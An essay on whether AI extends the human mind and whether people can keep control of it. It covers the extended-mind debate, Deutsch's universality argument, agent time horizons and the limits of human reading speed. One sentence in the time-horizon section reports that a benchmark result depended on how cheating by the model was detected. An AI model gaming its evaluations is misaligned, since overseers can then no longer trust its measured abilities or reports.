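# AI as an Extension of Human Thinking, and Whether Devices Can Outpace Their Users

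## What it means to call AI an extension of the human mind

Calling artificial intelligence an extension of the human mind means grouping it with older tools that help people think. A pencil lets a person work through a long sum without holding every digit in memory, and a calculator does the sum itself. A chess engine, a program that searches through the possible continuations of a game, proposes a move that its user might never have considered. On this view, a chatbot that drafts a letter or writes a computer program is another such tool. Many people find this reassuring because simple tools like pencils have stayed under their users' control.

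The idea is older than present-day AI. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed that people could augment their intellect by solving problems with interactive computers. The essay *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* describes his proposal's influence on Alan Kay at the research centre Xerox PARC and Steve Jobs at Apple. Ken Archer, a product manager for responsible AI at Microsoft, and Harald Wiltsche, a professor at Linköping University, present a recent version in Microsoft Research's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (May 2026). Their premise is that human language already contains the ways people have learned to pick out things in the world and relate them to one another. On this view, AI systems learn those structures from text and extend them, so any intelligence they show derives from human intelligence. Archer and Wiltsche conclude that "humans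 remain responsible for how it is understood, governed, and used."

The everyday version of the argument goes further, concluding that people will stay in control of AI because AI is a tool and people control their tools. Archer and Wiltsche do not claim this much. Someone can be responsible for something they no longer control, as the owner of a runaway horse is, and they hold that the builders of AI systems must put safeguards in place to constrain and monitor what those systems do. The objection to the everyday argument is that a device can work faster than its user can follow, reach results the user cannot understand, and leave the user with nothing to add. How serious this objection is depends on which part of the argument it applies to.

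### Three claims inside the argument

An *external device* here means anything outside the body that does part of a person's thinking, such as a notebook or an AI system. The *part-of-the-mind claim* is that a device in regular use is literally part of its user's mind, which philosophers call the extended mind thesis. The *matching claim* is that a person using a machine can do or understand anything the machine can. The *control claim* is that because AI is a tool, its users will remain in charge of it. People who accept one of these claims tend to assume the other two as well.

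Even if an AI system is part of its user's mind, the user may be unable to follow what it does, because people cannot follow much of what goes on in their own heads. Nobody can tell by introspection, for example, how their visual system builds a scene with depth from two flat images. If a process in the brain can belong to someone's mind without their understanding it, so can a process in a computer. A mathematician's AI system might therefore count as part of her mind and still produce proofs that she cannot follow.

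Even if the matching claim is true without exception, and a person with a machine can eventually understand everything the machine did, controlling the machine requires understanding it in time to act. A person in charge of a program that places thousands of stock-market orders a second could explain every order if she had the log and a free month, but the program may have lost the money in the first minute.

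People can also control something when the other two claims about it are false. A passenger can pull the emergency brake and stop a train that is not part of his mind and that he could not build or drive. People may therefore be able to stop an AI system they cannot understand, and showing that AI derives entirely from human language would not establish that anyone can stop it.

### Control, outpacing and complementarity

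*Control* means a user's ability to notice what a device is doing, judge it, and change or stop it in time. A nurse in charge of a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein lacks control if she is out of the room and does not notice that the rate has jumped, if she sees the rate but does not know the drug well enough to judge it, or if she recognizes the error only after the dose has gone in. How long a user has to act depends on how quickly the harm arrives and whether anyone can undo it. A writer can correct a letter a week after drafting it, as long as nobody has read it yet.

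A device *outpaces* its user when it works faster than the user can follow, does things the user can't understand, or leaves the user little or nothing to contribute. Speed mostly threatens the user's ability to notice and act in time, while a gap in understanding threatens their judgement. Losing the ability to contribute threatens control less directly. A user with nothing left to add may keep control by being able to switch the device off, but others then have much less reason to slow the work down and wait for that user, and an employer or a competitor may well decide not to.

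Researchers can measure whether a person still contributes. *Complementarity* means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Suppose a doctor reads 80 of 100 X-rays correctly, a program reads 90 correctly, and the two together read 86 correctly. The program extends the doctor's abilities, since she reads six more X-rays correctly with it, but the patients would have done better with the program alone. To achieve complementarity, the doctor would have to correct more of the program's ten errors than she introduces among its 90 correct readings.

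This distinction is hard to see with pencils and calculators. A pencil can't solve sums by itself, so A is zero and any help it gives the user counts as complementarity. Whether the user improves on the device only becomes a question once the device can do the whole job alone.

### What it costs to check

A calculator gives 4,873 × 6,219 = 30,305,187. Working that out by hand takes sixteen single-digit multiplications, a lot of carrying and adding up four rows of figures. Checking it takes only two small multiplications. The user can round the numbers to 5,000 and 6,000, whose product is 30,000,000, so the answer is about the right size. The last digits, 3 and 9, multiply to 27, so the answer should end in 7, and it does. For a pair of ten-digit numbers, the full calculation takes a hundred single-digit multiplications, but this kind of check still takes only two.

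The check misses some errors, such as the wrong answer 30,350,187, which has two digits swapped but passes both parts. But it does catch the mistakes people are likely to make with a calculator, which are mostly typing slips. Anyone who types 487 for 4,873, for example, gets an answer about ten times too small. The user can notice this and discard the answer before using it, without following any of the machine's steps. The comparison of AI with tools is reassuring largely because arithmetic is much easier to check than to do, which may not be true of other kinds of work.

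Chess players can check an engine's advice only in some cases. If an engine shows checkmate in two moves, its user can go through the possible replies and confirm it. If it recommends a quiet knight move in the middle of the game, the user can see that the move is legal, but the reasons to prefer it to the thirty or so alternatives lie in the millions of positions the engine has searched. Chess has no quick test like checking the last digit of a calculation. A player who dislikes the move may be wrong, since engines now beat every human player. The user could ask a second engine, but would then be relying on a device for the check as well.

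Language models are harder to classify. Engineers build a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers until the program is good at predicting how passages from an enormous body of writing continue. They then train it further to produce more of the answers that people prefer or that pass automatic tests. To answer a question, the model computes a likely next fragment of text, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. Microsoft Research traces these models' fluency and their well-known errors to the way they learn. A model picks up how concepts tend to relate in human writing and continues those patterns, whereas contact with the world also corrects a person's beliefs. As a result, a model can state something false fluently and confidently, which specialists call a hallucination.

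The effort needed to check a language model's answer depends on the request. A reader can look up a quotation in a minute, and a programmer can run code against a set of tests. But if a lawyer asks for a one-page summary of a three-hundred-page contract, she has to read the contract to be sure the summary leaves out nothing important, which is the work she was hoping to avoid. Errors are also harder to notice than on a calculator, because a mistyped sum often comes out absurdly large or small, while a false sentence from a language model tends to read like a true one.

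There is some reason to think that AI is strongest where its work is easy to check. Developers train models by reinforcement, which rewards successful attempts, and this works best in coding and mathematics, where software can verify a solution automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, went beyond such tasks by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. For now, then, the tasks AI does well are to a fair degree the ones that are easy to check, which supports the view that AI is a tool. The overlap is imperfect, because code can pass every automatic test and still be code that no colleague would want to maintain.

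### Tools that answer and agents that act

In the sense the pencil argument requires, a *tool* does a limited job when someone uses it, then waits for the user to choose the next step. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no approval of each step. The same language model can be used as either. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a command, such as one to open a file, search the web or run a program. The surrounding software executes the command and returns the result to the model as text, and the model writes another command. This repeats until the job is finished or the system hits a limit.

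When a program only answers, a person must act on an answer before it affects the world. An agent affects the world as it works, and its user may see only the outcome. It is still a tool in the loose sense that somebody built it and started it, but it takes many more steps between one human decision and the next.

Long chains of steps are also fragile. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of going right and no error is repaired, a chain of a hundred steps comes out right only about 37 per cent of the time. This fits an early observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills any single step required. Agents have improved a great deal since, and how far they now get has to be measured.

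### How long AI systems now work unattended

METR's standard measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system completes on half of its attempts. The system itself may take much less time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's data for early October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At an 80 per cent success rate, its horizon is about 70 minutes. METR is wary of its results at the top of the range. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) warned that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that capabilities relevant to AI research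 and development are also becoming harder to measure.

Figures from real work have begun to appear alongside these test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November, reports that the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In March the shares were 23 and 13 per cent. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas...* (2026) repeats this caveat. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a much more sceptical conclusion from company data of this kind. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and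 sixteen at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure in the AI's favour. He attributes much of the gap between these figures and benchmark results to benchmarks' preference for tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail.

These numbers conflict less than they appear to, since they come from different tasks and different standards of success. The stricter standard matters more for control, because an agent that fails half the time leaves its user to check everything it delivers. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

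The amount of work to check has grown. According to Infobae's account of the OpenAI figures, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, and two-thirds of them had four or more agents running at once at peak times. No one can watch all of that as it happens, so OpenAI describes human control over this work as control over decisions. In its September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), the company wrote that people still choose its research aims and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. METR reached a similar finding about Anthropic after an eleven-week investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It found that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, though it saw "some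 signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon."

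## Whether a device can be part of its user's mind

A research assistant is a separate person from the researcher, however much of the work the assistant does. The part-of-the-mind claim is that some devices, unlike the assistant, are part of their user's mind. The standard defence of this claim is an article by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, though Clark believed it more strongly than Chalmers did.

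### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. The researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that turning a shape in imagination takes about a second, while pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about a third of that. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which means players use the button to think. If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the button does, it would seem natural to count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and the button does the same work outside the skull.

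Under the parity principle, the rule behind this example, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head.

The best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, whose memory is sound, hears of the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry did for him what a memory did for her.

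Otto uses his notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory. This is a reply to a sceptic who says that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and learned the street when he looked. One could equally say that Inga believed only that her memory held the address, and learned the street when she recalled it. Nobody does, because she uses her memory without thinking about it.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto, physically identical to him, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, Clark and Chalmers conclude that a belief can lie partly outside the head. The thesis may be less comforting than it seems, because the twin's mistaken entry is then his own false belief, with nothing in his head to check it against, rather than bad information from elsewhere, as an error in a guidebook would be.

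Only some of what a person looks up counts as part of their mind. In Otto's case, the notebook is constantly available, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He can get at the information easily, and he trusts it automatically. He also endorsed each entry in the past, which is why he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement was necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, leaves it off the list and explains that trust means what the user retrieves "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny." Neither version covers conscious experience, which both men allow may occur only in the head.

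### The objection that coupling is not enough

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke aimed at Clark, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Two things are coupled when they interact closely, but this does not make one part of the other. For example, the nerve cells that lead into a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled. They add that a rock could become part of someone's memory if keeping it to hand and trusting it were enough.

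Adams and Aizawa think a thing belongs to the mind because of the kind of process that goes on in it. They propose that thinking involves states whose meaning does not come from convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" refer to a street because readers of English agree on how to use them, while Inga's thought of the street needs no such agreement. Thinking also follows patterns that psychologists have found in brains. For instance, people remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, but Otto's notebook has no such bias. Adams and Aizawa draw this conclusion from evidence about human beings, and they accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond a body.

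They are right that coupling is not enough. But the argument about Otto rests on what the notebook does, which is help him find the museum, and a rock can't do that. Replying to another critic, Terry Dartnall, Clark agrees that the notebook alone would not think, but adds that in this respect "it is no worse off than a single neuron." The same answer works for the pencil, since a mathematician can think with it even if it has no beliefs about arithmetic. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred Adams) and Maher also deny that the argument commits the fallacy, but their own test is demanding, because it requires the person and the device as a whole to take responsibility for what they mean.

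The two sides also disagree about meaning. Clark points out that a person who pictures overlapping circles to solve a logic problem is plainly thinking, even though the circles get their meaning from convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention determines what the circles mean on paper, but that a mental picture of them may get its meaning another way. Clark also suspects that the processes inside the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from Otto's use of his notebook.

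Adams and Aizawa compared the brain with DVD players, mobile phones and personal computers. The brain could handle language and recognize faces while those devices could not, and they took this as a sign that the brain processes information differently. A phone can now do both, so this difference in ability is no longer evidence of different processing, although a phone may still do these things in a way quite unlike a brain.

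Much of the remaining disagreement is about how widely to use words like "mind" and "belief". Clark and Chalmers say they are recommending a wider use of "belief", whatever the standard use may be, and Clark admits that he does not know how to argue further with people whose intuitions differ from his. No test of an AI system would settle this disagreement, but we can still ask which devices would count as part of a user's mind if the thesis were true.

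### A calculator, a chess engine and a language model

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers asked what would follow if people always carried a pocket calculator. Most people with a phone now have one easily available, but it is more plausibly part of the mind of a shopkeeper who uses it for every sum than of someone who opens it twice a year. A strong chess engine also fits on a phone and suggests a move within seconds, but tournament rules ban engines during play, so competitors can't use one when it would help most.

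A language model is nearly as easy to reach, and some people consult one about almost everything. But it depends on a company that can alter the model or raise the price. Clark and Chalmers do not think this sort of risk disqualifies a device, since surgery or heavy drinking can also interfere with memory. They expected the Internet to fail their conditions for anyone who was not "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting." Heavy reliance on computers is no longer unusual, so the answer now depends more on trust.

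All three devices normally fail the condition of past endorsement. People who use a calculator for a long multiplication have not already accepted the answer, and an engine's move or a model's paragraph may be just as new to its user. Taken strictly, the condition would exclude every device that works anything out. It suits a stored belief like Otto's, but the parity principle applies more directly to a process such as calculation. The calculator satisfies that principle because people also multiply in their heads. Nobody searches millions of chess positions in their head, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) argue in *AI Extenders* that the appeal to parity fails for abilities that no brain could have. They accept that such devices can extend a mind, but they use other arguments to show it.

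Most people trust a calculator's answer as automatically as a number they remember. Chess players often trust a strong engine's evaluation of a position more than their own, which exceeds what the condition requires. The condition is harder to apply to a language model. Otto wrote each entry in his notebook himself, and a calculator always gives the same product for the same numbers, but a language model generates each answer anew and may answer the same question differently an hour later. A user who found it right about one thing therefore has only limited evidence that it will be right about the next.

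Whether the model meets the condition depends on how its user treats it. Clark thought that mobile access to Google would not meet it, because people do not automatically accept what they find there. He also held that Otto's notebook would stop being part of his mind if Otto noticed that somebody had tampered with it and became cautious. By the same test, a language model is outside the mind of a lawyer who looks up every case it cites. A colleague who pastes the citations straight into a court filing has a better claim to have made the model part of his mind.

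This is a problem for anyone who hopes the thesis will ensure that users control their devices. Controlling a device includes judging what it produces, and a user who regularly does that no longer trusts it automatically. This hardly matters for a calculator, which rarely makes mistakes, but when a device makes them often, the users whose minds it is part of are the least likely to notice.

The conflict is only partial, because Clark requires users to accept the information more or less automatically, and people sometimes double-check their own memories too. Trust can also be limited to one subject. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a customer's beliefs about her favourite meals. Similarly, a writer might accept a model's spelling automatically but check every date.

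### Devices that supply the words

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clark argues that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of brains and other resources, and that recognizing this should change how people think about both the threats and the promises of AI. If he is right, thinking with a machine is natural. But people's history with older tools is weaker evidence about how generative AI will behave, because it produces new text and images, whereas a notebook holds only what somebody wrote in it.

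Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, start from this difference. They imagine a speaker who is trying to explain what is wrong with a philosopher's writing and cannot find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and carries on. The word expresses the speaker's opinion even though it came from someone else. They coined the term *midtended cognition*, for something between intention and extension, to describe cases in which a generative system supplies contributions like the colleague's. These contributions become part of what a person is intentionally making, and the person keeps some sense of being the author. A programmer who accepts a suggested ending for a half-typed line is doing this, while someone who requests a complete essay is closer to having a conversation.

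Philosophers often treat smooth, unthinking use as a sign that a tool has become part of its user. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a smart racket for which this sign is misleading. The racket predicts its player's strokes and changes them to improve her game, in ways she is not fully aware of. To her, it seems only to follow her movements. The smoother it feels, the less chance she has to notice which part of the stroke was hers.

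A writer may accept an AI's suggested words because they are what she was about to say, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that people also accept suggestions out of trust, laziness, or fear that their own work is worse. They imagine a diner hesitating over the wine list when her AI glasses whisper the name of a wine. She likes it and might have picked it herself, but she might just as easily have picked one of two others. The glasses suggested this one because someone had paid to promote it, so her feeling that she made the choice is poor evidence that she did.

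The philosopher Kim Sterelny had already objected that notebooks and other outside stores lie in a shared world, where other people can tamper with them. Clark replied that people take much of what they see on trust, which is why stage magic works, and that the possibility of tampering matters only if the risk of deception is higher than normal. The risk is small for a notebook in a coat pocket. The normal risk is harder to determine for a model whose maker can retrain it without users noticing.

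Hernández-Orallo and Vold draw the boundary of the mind so that it leaves out many AI systems. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the body that is coupled to a person and improves her thinking, but whose benefit disappears when she no longer has it. Their main example is translation. Someone who has a program translate a whole novel has handed the job over. Someone who studies the program's phrasing until she can produce it herself has learned from it and may no longer need it. The program extends her mind if she works alongside it, learning where it fails and correcting it as she goes. They expect that she and the program would translate better together than either could alone, which would be complementarity, but they do not test this.

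Hernández-Orallo and Vold count the program as an extension of its user's mind because it lacks autonomy. On their account, an agent that receives a goal and works on it for hours would be outside its user's mind. The comparison with a pencil therefore fits worst for the systems that people are least sure they can control.

An extender can learn its user's habits and adjust to them, which may make it more helpful. But Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that, because users like to save effort and companies like to make money, a device may take over more and more of the thinking before its user has gained much from it, until "the user loses control of the symbiotic situation."

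### From part of the mind to under control

Even if a language model is part of its user's mind, the control claim requires that the biological part of the mind direct the rest. Keith Butler, a critic of the extended mind, held that control always lies inside the head, and argued that this is a reason to exclude notebooks from the mind. Clark answered by applying the same test to the brain. If only the frontal lobes had final control, the mind would consist of the frontal lobes alone and would exclude a person's stored memories. It is also possible that no single part of the brain has final control.

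Clark thus defends the claim that Otto's notebook is part of his mind by denying that final control determines what belongs to a mind. That defence may well succeed, but it doesn't support the idea that the user is in charge. The argument about Otto doesn't show who or what directs the combined system.

In a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark writes that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of extended thinking. The word "currently" makes this a claim about the devices of the time. The same review challenges this claim and raises the possibility of systems in which a machine is at the centre and people extend what it can do. A simple example would be an AI agent that sends a person the one step it cannot do, then carries on with the answer.

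People cannot direct everything that goes on in their own heads, just as they cannot follow all of it. Someone who is afraid of spiders may know that the one in the bath is harmless and still be unable to pick it up.

Otto has a good deal of control over his notebook because it does nothing until he reads it and he wrote every entry himself. He can also cross out any entry he finds to be wrong. The notebook therefore looks like a better example for the control claim, but Otto would have just as much control if Adams and Aizawa were right that it lies outside his mind. A device that produces its own entries lacks the notebook's advantages of being passive and written by its user, whether or not it counts as part of the user's mind.

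A company may also have more control over the device than its user does. *Instrumental succession* describes today's AI as the early stage of a merger between human and machine thinking, and warns that a few powerful people and organizations are setting the terms through their commercial and technical decisions. If that is right, a person and her AI could form a single mind while someone else decides how a large part of it works.

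Accepting the thesis might make a device harder to stop. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Hernández-Orallo and Vold add that nobody should tamper with an extended mind without permission, or take away part of it because its owner can no longer pay. If a regulator ordered a company to withdraw a faulty model, that would then be closer to surgery than to a product recall. Users might also hesitate to switch the device off, since those who have lost skills by relying on it can be worse off without it than they were before they had it.

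## Whether people can match any machine by using it

David Deutsch, a physicist at the University of Oxford and a founder of quantum computing, is the best-known defender of the claim that a person using a machine can do or understand whatever the machine can. Others have taken up his argument. The essay *The most dangerous idea ever is that humans will be vastly transcended*, for example, uses it to argue that AI will not leave people far behind.

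### Deutsch's argument from universal computers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If brains lack only speed or memory, Deutsch argues, people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If brains lack something that no machine could supply, Deutsch argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the passage.

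Deutsch gave a fuller version in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a brain can run any program that any computer can run, a property called universality or Turing-completeness. As hardware, it therefore differs from other computers only in speed and memory, and people can add both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to think just as fast. Deutsch applied the same reasoning to specialized parts of the brain. If someone lacked the part needed for love or for mathematical insight, an artificial device could send the same signals to the rest of the brain.

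The other half of the argument is about software. Deutsch thinks a human mind with enough hardware could form any concept, because people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation. He told Patel that no experiment could prove this wrong. But he thinks anyone who says a problem is beyond human understanding must explain why, and he finds the explanations offered so far bad. He concludes that no machine could understand something that people cannot.

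His argument is about artificial general intelligences, or AGIs, which would create explanations as people do and would therefore be people themselves. He does not regard present AI as an early version of one. In the book, he wrote that chatbots might become much better at imitating humans without coming any closer to thinking. A talk summary in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* describes AI as "the opposite of AGI." People who take reassurance about language models from his argument are therefore applying it to machines it was not about. It may hold for language models anyway, since people who could understand everything an AGI understands could presumably understand the output of a lesser program.

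### What a person could compute, given time

The claim that brains are universal is the most secure part of the argument. A person who knows the rules of a program can carry it out by hand, given enough paper and time, but it may take her very long. Suppose a chess engine examines ten million positions a second, and a person takes a minute per position. She would need nineteen years without sleep to reproduce one second of the engine's work. She would arrive at the same move, but too late to use it in the game.

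Deutsch acknowledged this when he told Patel that people would need longer than the age of the universe to solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He also said that understanding universality requires separating what a computer can work out in principle from what it has the time and memory to work out. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) uses this distinction against him, arguing that two universal computers can differ enormously in what they get done, so universality does not make them equally capable. Deutsch replies that people can add speed and memory, so the argument depends on how they would do so.

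Patel also questioned whether all people can understand the same things. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could learn to, unless they had something like brain damage. He compared them to Brett Hall, a defender of his ideas, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

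Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that inherited hardware matters. Deutsch said that adults might treat both twins similarly because of some trait that nobody has identified. Patel's explanation is simpler, because Deutsch's requires parents in different families to respond to a trait that researchers have missed. But IQ scores cannot show that some ideas will always be beyond a person's reach. Deutsch's defenders also have a point against Patel's wider theory that intelligence comes from hardware and scale. According to the notes for their podcast episode *Computational and Explanatory Universality (IQ part 2)*, Patel admits that the theory has problems.

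Even if Deutsch is right about all of this, it would not help much with control. Hall may be capable of learning Mandarin, but he could not supervise a negotiation in Mandarin this afternoon.

### A faster computer beside the brain, or inside it

Using a fast computer to speed up one's thinking could mean two things. A computer on a desk gives its user results sooner, but the user still reads them and thinks about them at the old pace. A computer that became part of the brain could speed up the thinking itself. Pencils and present-day AI systems are like the computer on the desk, while Deutsch's conclusion depends on something more like the computer in the brain.

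A commenter in the discussion of Deutsch's book argues that a pencil helped Einstein because the important results ended up in his head, where he could go on reasoning with them. But someone might build a computer that perfectly simulated a human being and still not understand the simulation. The commenter accepts that slowly adding better hardware to the brain would be different, and that a future self with such a brain might understand anything. But that future self could not come back and explain it all to the present one, any more than an adult could explain advanced algebra to himself as a small child.

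The devices that come closest to this are brain-computer interfaces, which record or stimulate brain activity. Jiang (2026) writes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that they can bypass damaged nerves, and that recent systems can decode the words a person is trying to say and reconstruct some of the meaning of language a person hears or imagines. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, writes that implants in the cortex already communicate at about the speed of average typing or texting. He writes for Paradromics, a company that makes such implants, so he has no obvious reason to understate their speed. Typing speed is a great gain for someone who cannot move or speak, but most people can already match it with their hands.

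Jiang doubts that adding electrodes will speed people up indefinitely. An implant can record more signals than a program can decode, and a program can decode more than the person wants to express. When someone is about to speak, for example, several words may be active in her brain although she will choose only one. Sending them all would be faster, but the output would no longer be what she chose to say. Selecting and confirming what she means takes time, however many electrodes she has.

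Putting skills into the brain looks just as hard. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else would not make that person a pianist, because the activity suits the first pianist's hands, hearing and years of practice. Jiang sets aside the question of whether an implant could write facts alone into a brain. That ability would support the claim that people can match any machine by using it more than transferring skills would, but no one can rely on it to supervise an AI system today.

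### Ten bits a second

How much an implant could help depends partly on how fast its user's brain works. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

They count how many different things a person could do in a given time. A very fast typist, at 120 words a minute, presses about ten keys a second. Each key carries only about one bit, because English spelling makes most letters easy to predict from the ones before, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Meister explained this rate another way in an interview with The Transmitter, saying that a typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and that picking one takes about ten yes-or-no answers.

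Slow fingers might explain this, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats of memory, as The New York Times (2024) describes. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded. It takes about 65 bits to specify one of the cube's 43 quintillion or so arrangements. Tommy Cherry studied his cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Munkhshur Narmandakh set a record by memorizing 1,467 ones and zeros in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second.

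The senses take in far more. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that the eye has six million cones, the cells that detect colour, and that each puts out about 270 bits a second, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits a second. Almost none of this affects what a person chooses to do.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object to the estimate because it leaves out the unconscious control of movement. Someone who trips and recovers makes many rapid corrections without thinking about them, and counting these would make the rate much higher. But Sauerbrei told the New York Times that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and judging a machine's work is a conscious task.

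Angle objects that the figure ignores most of what people experience. He imagines a game where a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision, but the player also sees the animal, aims and feels the ball leave his hands. This wider experience is a good reason to build implants that restore sight or movement, but it does not suggest that the player could decide any faster.

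The exact number is less certain. Xie and Alanwar give 39 bits a second for speech and between 28 and 45 for reading, and they consider such estimates accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so thought inside the brain could still be faster. The figure also measures how quickly people choose, not how deeply they understand. For example, "It's the same bug as last week" carries few bits, but it may tell a colleague everything she needs to know.

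It is an open question whether engineering could raise the limit. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it," although he added that nobody really knows why it exists. Meister said the limit would be less puzzling if people could have a thousand thoughts at once, each at 10 bits a second. An AI company can do something like this by running a thousand copies of its model.

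### One reader and a thousand copies

Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute, slightly more than the 238 that Xie and Alanwar give for non-fiction, and a language model writes 75 words a second. Models vary a good deal, so the second figure is only an assumption. The model then writes 4,500 words a minute, or 270,000 an hour. That is about as much as three novels, and the person would need eighteen hours to read it.

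For a short job, a person could run one copy of the model for an hour, stop it and take two days to read the result. But a thousand copies would write 270 million words in the same hour. She would need 18,000 hours to read them, or nine years at 2,000 working hours a year. If she had only an hour, she could read 15,000 words, which leaves fifteen words to summarize each copy's three novels' worth of work.

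These assumptions favour the machine in one way, because real agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run, and much of what they write is repetition or abandoned drafts. If only a tenth of the output mattered, the thousand copies would still produce that tenth 1,800 times as fast as she could read it. But the example also favours her by counting reading as checking, when checking a page of a difficult proof may take a whole morning.

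Even an implant that made a person read twenty times as fast, with no loss of understanding, would let her keep up with only one copy of the AI, not two. Doubling the number of copies mostly means paying for more computers, whereas nobody knows how to double the speed of a brain.

A company could hire more readers, but it would take 18,000 to keep up with the thousand copies, and each would know only a tiny part of the whole. They would then need to explain their parts to one another, at about 39 bits a second.

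### What a summary leaves to trust

A defender of Deutsch can answer that nobody needs to read all this. People understand things through explanations, which can be much shorter than the work that produced them. An astronomer who understands why planets move in ellipses doesn't need to see every calculation of where Mars will be next year. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise count the tools people use as part of human ability.

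The best support for this reply comes from mathematics. Once mathematicians have defined an idea, they can refer to it by name and build further definitions on it. Xie and Alanwar describe an analysis of Mathlib, a library of mathematics written for a proof-checking program called Lean. As definitions build on one another, their length written out in full grows exponentially, but their length on the page stays roughly constant. A mathematician can therefore understand an idea whose full statement she could never read. Similarly, Deutsch points out that even if a law of nature contained a function nobody could calculate, physicists could still understand the function's properties.

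People may be able to understand what a thousand copies have found, despite the difference in reading speeds. If the copies discover a new principle and explain it well, one person might learn it in an afternoon. Researchers can test whether this works in practice, as they did when they taught chess grandmasters ideas taken from an engine.

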